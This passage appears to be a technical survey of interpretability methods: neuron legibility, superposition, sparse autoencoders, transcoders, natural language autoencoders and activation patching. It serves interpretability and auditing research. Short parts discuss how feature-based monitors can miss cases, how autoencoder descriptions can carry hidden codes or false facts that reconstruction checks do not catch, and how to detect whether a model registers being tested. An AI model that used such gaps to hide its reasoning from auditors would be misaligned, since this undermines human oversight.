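In an essay of October 2026, Cammarata disputes the founding examples, though he presents his view as a working hypothesis. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting. As for the car among the dog neurons, he says nothing later in the network uses that combination, so the network cannot have been storing a car there for later use. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

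Cammarata's retraining experiment is stronger evidence than these rereadings. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He then found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars of many kinds, where larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This is evidence against the account that a network combines unrelated features when it has too few neurons, which predicts more arbitrary mixtures in small versions.

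*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that an earlier change of architecture, a new activation function, raised from 35% to 60% the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis, with no loss of performance. But it may have done so by making other features harder to find. Counting interpretable neurons would not reveal features hidden in this way, either in that model or in the retrained InceptionV1.

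Neurons don't work well as units in every image network either. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the older classifier AlexNet. Explanations built on principal components captured more of the network's function, and people understood them better. AlexNet predates the improvements that Cammarata used, so both results may be right, and how well neurons work as units may depend on the architecture.

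### Whether strong activations have a short description

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main role and roughly 7% have a pair of related roles. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In the sets he examined more closely, looking only at strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but he warns that these samples were small. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

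These percentages depend on what counts as a single function. Cammarata traces most of the remaining mixtures to a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic, even though its development shows that these uses belong to one family.

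*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five criteria in use for deciding whether a unit has a single meaning: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, has a short description in words, plays one causal role, or cannot be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, the neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel has one effect on the output but fires on inputs with almost nothing in common.

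Tigges and colleagues used the causal criterion. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and which later ones use its output, then grouped its firings into modes by the role it played. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest causally, although some were genuinely polysemantic. Their descriptions also did well in the tests covered earlier. Detection against random text was 95% accurate, and simulations based on the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

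Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the residual stream, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron can add only one concept at a time and still fire in unrelated settings, as the "John" neuron does. Their result therefore answers the old objection about polysemantic neurons only for those who care more about a neuron's effect than about what triggers it.

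A blind comparison would settle how far strong activations can be described briefly. One group would describe neurons drawn at random from several models, and a second group would score the descriptions by correlation on fresh text that includes near misses. Random directions in the same layer and sparse autoencoder units would go through the same process as baselines. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

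The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory should predict what happens in unfamiliar situations, since unexpected behaviour was the reason for studying models' internals. It proposes harder material: gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, tokens known to trigger strange behaviour, and sequences whose pattern the model must learn from the prompt. If descriptions written from ordinary text still predict activations on this material, the case for studying single neurons becomes much stronger.

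### Whether weak activations matter

A description of a neuron's strong firings leaves out most of its activity. This does little harm if the network hardly uses the rest, which Tigges and colleagues tested in a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP block in this model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. On each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss, which measures prediction error, rose by 2.9%.

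Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small depends on how it is measured. Bushnaq (2024) argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that researchers should translate a rise in loss into the training compute needed to reverse it, because late improvements take a lot of compute. The Chinchilla scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs, allows a rough conversion. Under this law, training cannot reduce the loss below 1.69, and the excess over 1.69 shrinks roughly as compute to the power −0.15. For a model with a loss of 2.0, a 2.9% rise increases the excess from 0.31 to 0.37, about the level a model trained with a third of the compute would reach. The constants come from other models and other text, so this estimate shows only the order of magnitude.

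By the same measure, sparse autoencoders did worse in 2024. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best into a single layer usually left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth of the compute. The comparison is loose because an autoencoder in the residual stream has to reconstruct everything that passes through it, whereas Tigges and colleagues altered only the selected experts. However, they cut neurons in every layer at once, and the model still performed fairly well.

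An average can also hide concentrated damage. With a starting loss of 2.0, the rise averages 0.058 per token. If all of it fell on one token in a hundred, possibly the tokens an auditor cares about most, the loss on each of those would go up by 5.8, and the model would give the correct token about 1/330 of its earlier probability.

inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, they fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and asked how many neurons a model had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts and use every neuron on every token, the share fell with size. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. This agrees with the earlier finding of Voita and colleagues that larger models have more dead neurons and more neurons that respond only to particular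 tokens. But the number of neurons a model needed went up in every family:

| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Both trends are real, and each supports a different side. The falling share suggests that large models are sparser, while the rising count means that there is more to explain about every token. The count somewhat overstates the growth, because larger models start from a lower loss, which makes a limit of 2.9% of that loss tighter. Larger models also have more layers (62 in the largest Gemma 3 and 18 in the smallest), and the count per layer rises about sixfold.

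The 92.2% figure also excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. Including its neurons raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same rise in loss, which is still sparser than the largest Gemma 3.

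In mixture-of-experts models, neurons may look selective partly because each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it, and those tokens are already alike. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They had not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

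To find out whether weak activations matter, researchers could remove them while the model does long calculations, recalls rare facts or responds to jailbreaks. They should report how the damage is spread over tokens and tasks, as well as the average. If the damage is not much greater on any task than on average, descriptions can safely leave out the weak range.

### Whether superposition exists

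*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemantic neurons from superposition, though many discussions treat the first as proof of the second. Suppose two neurons compute (x1 + x2)/√2 and (x1 − x2)/√2, ignoring their activation function. Both respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But there are only as many features as neurons, and adding or subtracting the two activations recovers each feature without interference. The feature directions are simply rotated relative to the neurons. Polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network represents features non-linearly, or composes its representations without any separate features.

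Superposition can also be present when each pole of a neuron represents only one feature. For example, a neuron whose activation is x1 − x2 stores two unrelated features in one dimension, one at each pole, as in the toy model. Cammarata counts poles, so he would count this neuron as two single-feature poles. His 90% figure therefore does not rule out this kind of superposition.

Even if every neuron were legible, the residual stream could still hold many features in superposition. The 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write into a stream that is 4,096 numbers wide, which has room for at most 4,096 directions that don't interfere with one another. Unless the neurons write along very few distinct directions, their contributions have to overlap. A researcher who starts from the stream will therefore find features harder to separate than one who starts from the neurons. But the overlap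 doesn't necessarily make the stream unreadable. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

*We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, a forum comment, takes superposition for granted and treats it as more surprising that features ever line up with single neurons. It argues that a well-trained network with many sparse features to represent would waste capacity by giving each its own dimension. This is a sound argument about what training should favour, but Cammarata objects that nobody has shown a trained network storing features in superposition among its neurons and then using the result.

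To show that a layer uses superposition, researchers would have to find more features in it than it has neurons, and recover all of them on new text. They would then have to show that later layers use those features through combinations of neurons. Removing one such combination should disturb the behaviour linked to its feature, while removing an equally large random combination of the same neurons should not. The network should also do worse on two features that share neurons when both occur together.

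### Whether legible neurons add up to an understood network

The strongest results for neurons concern narrow behaviours. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which continues work that the research organisation Transluce released in November 2025, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the circuits of neurons that cause a given output can be as sparse as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders, but a more precise way of estimating each neuron's influence removed the difference. A circuit of about 100 neurons is enough for subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject.

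The circuit of a hundred neurons accounts for the choice between two forms of a verb, while the 286,000 neurons cover nearly everything the largest Gemma 3 computes in predicting one token. At ten words per neuron, describing them all would take almost three million words. That is too much to read in practice, so explaining the whole prediction would also require a theory of how the neurons work together.

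The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with factual knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so each one is understandable, but a full explanation has to include many of them.

Critics of Cammarata's essay have mostly objected to this step from neurons to networks. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives three reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel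 Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability.

Potts's complaint applies more to the essay than to the measurements that Tigges and colleagues published three weeks later. Hilton's percentage is hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure what fraction of a network someone understands, but his point doesn't depend on it. Someone can know what each of a million parts responds to and still be unable to say what the whole will do. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Shafran, Geiger and Geva use such combinations as their unit of study in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, building features from groups of neurons.

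Nanda's reaction fits a position he held before the essay appeared. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. A team with that aim will care more about what neurons help it do than about whether they are clean.

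Two measurements would show how much of a network its neuron descriptions explain. The first extends the simulation test. Researchers would replace every activation in a layer, and then in every layer, with the value a judge predicts from the descriptions, and measure the loss. We can't infer the result from the 73% of damage recovered for one neuron at a time, because small errors in thousands of neurons may cancel out or build up from layer to layer. The second follows testingthewaters, who suggests asking whether an explanation of a model's behaviour helps us more than reading the prompt would. One group would predict what a model does on unfamiliar prompts with the neuron descriptions, and another without them. If the first group did no better, the descriptions could be accurate for every neuron and still not explain the model.

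## Learned features and plain-language descriptions of activations

A concept may involve many neurons, and the residual stream has none, so researchers train a second model on the activations of the model they are studying. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders split an activation into entries from a learned dictionary. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe it in sentences.

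### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation vector **x** into a much longer list of strengths **z**, most of them 0, and then rebuilds **x** from that list. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, the longer list can represent them separately.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. The encoder computes **z** = *f*(**Ex** + **b**), where *f* is ReLU or another function that outputs many zeros. The decoder computes the reconstruction **x̂** = **Dz** + **c**. Each column of **D** is a direction in activation space, which researchers usually call a feature. Training adjusts **E**, **D**, **b** and **c** to minimise the average of

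‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|z1| + |z2| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with every strength above 0. The developer sets the penalty's weight, λ.

Take the activation (p, q, r) = (3.8, 2.4, 0.2), a dictionary of four entries and a decoder bias of 0.

| Entry | Direction | Strength, from the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | ReLU(p − 0.75q) = 2 |
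| 2 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | ReLU(1.25q) = 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | ReLU(r − 0.3) = 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, −1) | ReLU(−r − 0.3) = 0 |

The decoder returns 2·(1, 0, 0) + 3·(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.8, 2.4, 0). The activation is therefore two active features plus a remainder of (0, 0, 0.2), which gives a squared error of 0.04. Entry 3 could remove that error at a strength of 0.2, but with λ = 0.5 this would add 0.1 to the penalty, so the total loss is lower with it off. The penalty would also make the strengths of 2 and 3 slightly smaller than the values that fit best. A TopK SAE avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest strengths.

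The developer also chooses the size of the dictionary. For Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream is 2,304 numbers wide, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 entries and let between 80 and 320 be active at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that larger dictionaries rebuild activations more accurately. A larger dictionary also changes which features the autoencoder learns.

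### Transcoders

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in the network, but not how a layer computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point to the MLP block as the obstacle to tracing this computation. An SAE feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own non-linearity, so following one feature through the block means following all of those neurons.

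A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and penalty as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its error term is ‖MLP(**x**) − **x̂**‖². In the network that computes |x1 − x2|, the input (0.9, 0.2) produces the hidden activations (0.7, 0) and the output 0.7. An SAE on the hidden layer would be trained to reconstruct those activations, while a transcoder would be trained to predict 0.7 from (0.9, 0.2). The transcoder's entries can therefore replace the layer's computation, and a reader can see what activates each entry and what it adds to the output.

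### How much performance the reconstruction costs

The reconstruction error weights all directions equally, but the network may not. The example reconstruction keeps 99.8% of the activation's squared length, yet if the next layer depends mainly on the third coordinate, the reconstruction has lost the information that layer needs. A user should therefore replace the original activation with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure the rise in next-token loss.

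*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual score, which divides this rise by the rise that follows when zeros replace the activations. Zeros increase the loss so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 10 with zeros and 2.2 with the reconstruction. The score is 0.2/8, or only 2.5%, even though, by the Chinchilla conversion used earlier, a model trained with about 4% of the compute would also reach 2.2. The raw rise in loss is more informative and allows fairer comparisons. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, compares dictionaries that cause a similar rise.

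### Whether features recur across training seeds

An SAE starts from random weights. If its features were parts of the network, training with another random seed should produce the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the features of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Two SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with 32,000 entries, trained on a much smaller model, shared 42%, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of features appeared in only one run. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and TopK SAEs overlapped less than those trained with the sparsity penalty.

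A good description of a feature does not indicate that the feature will recur in another SAE. One feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on a detection test. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words, often foreign ones.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and got less discouraging results. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, although they compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. The unstable features fire less often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. This still did less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Descriptions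 of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

Together, the unstable features cover much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not simply noise. Two SAEs can divide that region differently, just as two people can draw different axes on the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also built dictionaries from features that had recurred across runs. After brief further training, these explained about as much variance as ordinary dictionaries. Someone who wants to base a claim on a particular feature can train a few more SAEs to see if it returns.

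### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measures this with classifiers that identify a word's first letter from a few SAE entries. Accuracy for L jumped when the classifier could use two entries instead of one, so the SAE had divided "starts with L" between them. Accuracy for N hardly changed. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

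Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a general feature, "starts with L", that doesn't activate on "lion" because a specific feature for that word activates instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the two features point at right angles and reconstructing the token "lion" takes each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the single entry, which leaves the general feature with an exception that its description doesn't mention.

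*A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. This is a problem for auditors, who may want width to find rare features and sparsity to keep the output readable. A monitor built on a general feature can miss cases that have their own, more specific features. If the general feature seems to detect words that begin with L, for example, its strongest activations won't reveal the gap, but running it on an independent list of such words will.

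### The random-network control

Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of trained language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models' activations. A language model then described the features, and a judge tested the descriptions. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, Pythia-6.9b, but the trained versions scored higher for small models.

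A random network can give legible features because it still turns each token into a consistent pattern of activations. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, the description scores fell nearly to chance. The features of random networks also tended to fire on one token or a few, while those of trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found only a little similarity between the features of a trained and a randomised Pythia-70m. SAEs may therefore still find learned features in trained networks, but a high average description score is evidence of learned computation only if the same pipeline scores clearly lower on a random network.

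Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead, either freezing its encoder or decoder at random values or keeping every decoder direction close to its random starting point. These versions nearly matched fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and in a test of how well single features pick out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). On targeted edits of the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. The mildest restriction still let a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn, so its results are weaker evidence about random directions than those of the frozen versions.

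Their more damaging test used synthetic vectors of 100 numbers, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known directions, with some directions far more common than others. Four SAE designs, given the correct dictionary size and sparsity, each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the TopK design recovered 43%. Auditors are often looking for rare features, and an SAE can miss most of them and still get a respectable reconstruction score.

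### Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) represents an activation as ordinary text, where an SAE uses a list of feature strengths. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word's vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor*, a copy cut off at the layer under study, predicts the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

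Untrained copies write nonsense about activations, so training begins with a warm start. Claude reads snippets of text and writes what a model might be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each description into a vector. Descriptions earn more reward the closer their vectors are to the original activation, and training makes high-reward descriptions more likely. The reconstructor is trained by regression during this stage, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its style after the warm start.

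The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. It was around 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs for three Claude models.

The text also became more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain, and scores rose during training on all three models. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. A language model that read only the original input would probably do well on all five, so the tests are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs reveal anything hidden.

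*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on facts that Qwen3-8B has trouble reporting, such as an essay writer's native language or the period of a piece of prose. For almost all of the 32 question wordings, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. This is good evidence that the descriptions bring out information the model holds but doesn't use when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so testing stronger models this way would require harder questions.

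Longer training did not always help. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, every score rose over the first 100 of 500 rounds. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a text and at naming a plausible method for a maths problem, though reconstruction kept improving.

### False statements

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes fit the input, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training while the quality of the writing declined. They also found that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more often true, so they advise looking for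 repeated themes and distrusting single details.

Open models have the same problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study of Qwen3.6-27B in which nearly every NLA description contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. It also cites Anurin's finding that released NLAs largely summarise their input. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions from another model's verbalizer, though the swap lost the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Descriptions that transfer this well probably draw heavily on the input the models share.

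Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in the descriptions by adding a reward for statements that a judge could confirm. When they applied it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Applying it only for the last 50 rounds largely avoided this. However, the judge can check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, since nobody can look up whether the model was "planning to mislead a grader".

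### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Anthropic's public explanation, *Natural language autoencoders*, counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, since nobody can check directly what an activation means. But suppose the verbalizer wrote "Peru" for every activation about Portugal and "Portugal" for every activation about Peru. A reconstructor trained on these descriptions would learn the swap and do just as well. Any consistent exchange of one text for another would work equally well, because the training objective compares two vectors and doesn't check the text against the facts. Only the warm start, the penalty on changes of style and the reconstructor's existing knowledge of English favour the ordinary meanings.

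*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the warm start matters by having Claude write false statements for it. After reinforcement learning, the resulting natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B explained 68% of the variance, though only 0.7% of its claims were true. An NLA with a normal warm start explained 70%, and its share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. The reconstructions may be good because a few correct details provide most of the information needed. Even the NLA started on false statements often quoted the last token correctly, and another NLA, whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, still explained 67% of the variance.

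Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed single claims in the descriptions of another NLA for the same model and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only 1.6% to 4.2% of 1,517 specific claims, depending on the threshold. This is a lower bound, since the test also missed most instances of a topic known to be in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little damage to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the general subject.

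In a small synthetic setting where Dingeto knew every fact, all five standard training runs developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. An independently trained reconstructor made little use of that wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in the Claude NLAs, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly. Their test can detect a code in the choice of words, but not one in the choice of false facts, such as the swap of Peru and Portugal, which would survive translation. An independent reconstructor is the better check for codes of that kind.

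A description can also identify an activation correctly but explain it wrongly. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description that links an activation to words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone, in which case an error in the second part would not make the reconstruction worse.

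Interventions can test whether the state a description picks out affects the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of an activation at the end of a line of verse, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", and changed related words to match. They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's own activation changed the planned rhyme about half the time, so the state that the text picked out does influence the rhyme. Similar tests support a weaker conclusion about whether a model believes it is being tested. Descriptions mentioned testing less often when researchers made the prompts more realistic, but Šekrst and Geld object that the same would happen if the state only registered that a prompt looked artificial.

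### Studying a stand-in

NLA descriptions have the clearest advantage over neuron labels when nobody knows what to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and in one case before the prompt's only apparent cue, the word "vodka". This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. Labels for single neurons might also have included "Russian", but the researchers would have had to pick it out from the labels of thousands of neurons active at each token. SAEs and transcoders shorten that list and can isolate a direction that doesn't match any single neuron.

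The price is a new way to be wrong. A neuron's activation is a number that the network itself computes, so only the description of it can be mistaken. A learned feature may not correspond to anything the network uses. Consider again the network

y = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)

which computes |x1 − x2| with three neurons. A transcoder could learn just two entries, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), and add them. It would match the network perfectly on every allowed input, and the sparsity penalty would favour it, since at most one entry is ever active. Its reader would conclude that the network has a unit for "x2 exceeds x1", which it does not. An experiment on the original network would expose the mistake. On the input (0.2, 0.9), setting the neuron ReLU(x2) to 0 changes the output from 0.7 to −0.2, a value that the transcoder's two entries can never produce.

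## Tracing a circuit and testing it by intervention

Setting one neuron to 0 was enough to refute the transcoder's account of a three-neuron network. A language model has too many parts to test in every combination, so researchers need a way to find the parts worth testing and a standard for accepting an explanation. They usually look for the circuit behind a single behaviour.

### The procedure

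1. **Fix a behaviour and a metric.** The behaviour should be narrow enough to score automatically. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for instance, a model should continue with "Mary". A common metric is the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities, and the difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John".
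2. **Build paired inputs.** Write a second prompt that matches the first except in the respect under study, such as which of the two people gives the drink.
3. **Locate the parts that matter.** Copy activations from a run on one prompt into a run on the other, and record how far the metric moves. Start with coarse parts, such as a whole layer at one position, then go on to attention heads, neurons and single connections.
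4. **Propose what each part computes.** Examine what activates it, where it attends if it is an attention head, and what it adds to the output.
5. **Test the account.** Disable everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives, then disable the circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears. Finally, predict what the model will do on inputs that played no part in the search.

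In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend searching for a circuit with prompts that differ only narrowly, because this isolates what each component tracks. Testing the proposed circuit requires a wide range of prompts that vary everything the explanation mentions.

### Activation patching

Step 3 relies on activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a "clean" prompt, which produces the behaviour, and saves the activations. The next run uses a "corrupted" prompt, which does not, but one activation is overwritten with its saved value. The usual score is

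share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on a corrupted one in which Mary gives the drink. Copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the difference to 2.0, which restores (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0), or 75%, of the gap between the two runs. The shares restored by different parts can add up to more than 100%, because a later part may only pass on what an earlier one computed.

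Patching finds only the parts of a model that respond to what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that process the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation finds those that process the language. Neither finds the parts that recognise a statement about a location, because those parts do the same thing in both runs.

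Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. If a behaviour needs both parts A and B, denoising A alone does not restore it because B is still corrupted, but noising either part breaks it. If either part is enough on its own, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other still produces the behaviour. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss parts of a circuit.

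Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference as a metric because parts of a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, and so contribute roughly additively to the logits. Probabilities distort these contributions, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Accuracy doesn't reflect changes too small to alter the answer. But the logit difference can also mislead, since a patch that only damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery, so it helps to check both logits separately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, the choice of metric and the choice of corruption could each change the conclusions.

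### Choosing the replacement value

Ablation needs no second prompt, but the researcher has to choose what replaces the activation. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the value from another input, which makes it the same as noising.

The choice of replacement value can change the conclusion even in the example network, where h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2. If all allowed inputs are equally likely, h1 averages 1/6. On the input (0.5, 0.1), h1 is 0.4. The table shows the output y when each of these values replaces h1.

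| Input | No change | h1 = 0 | h1 = 1/6 (mean) | h1 = 0.4 (from another input) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 1.1 |

On (0.2, 0.9), zero ablation suggests that h1 is irrelevant, but the other two methods suggest that it matters. Both results are correct because the methods test different things. Setting h1 to 0 shows what happens when the neuron is off, but it is already off on this input, so nothing changes. Setting h1 to its average shows what happens when it carries no information about the input, and the network depends on h1 being 0 here.

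The value 1.1 is larger than any output the unaltered network can produce, because the intervention makes both neurons active at once, which no allowed input does. In a large model, such impossible combinations may trigger computations that never occur in normal use, and an experimenter may mistake their effects for the role of the ablated part.

Zero has a natural meaning for a ReLU neuron but is arbitrary for an attention head, and later parts of the network may rely on the head's average output. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching activations between prompts rather than zero or mean ablation, because patching lets researchers control what changes and tends to keep activations closer to their usual range.

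### The circuit for indirect objects

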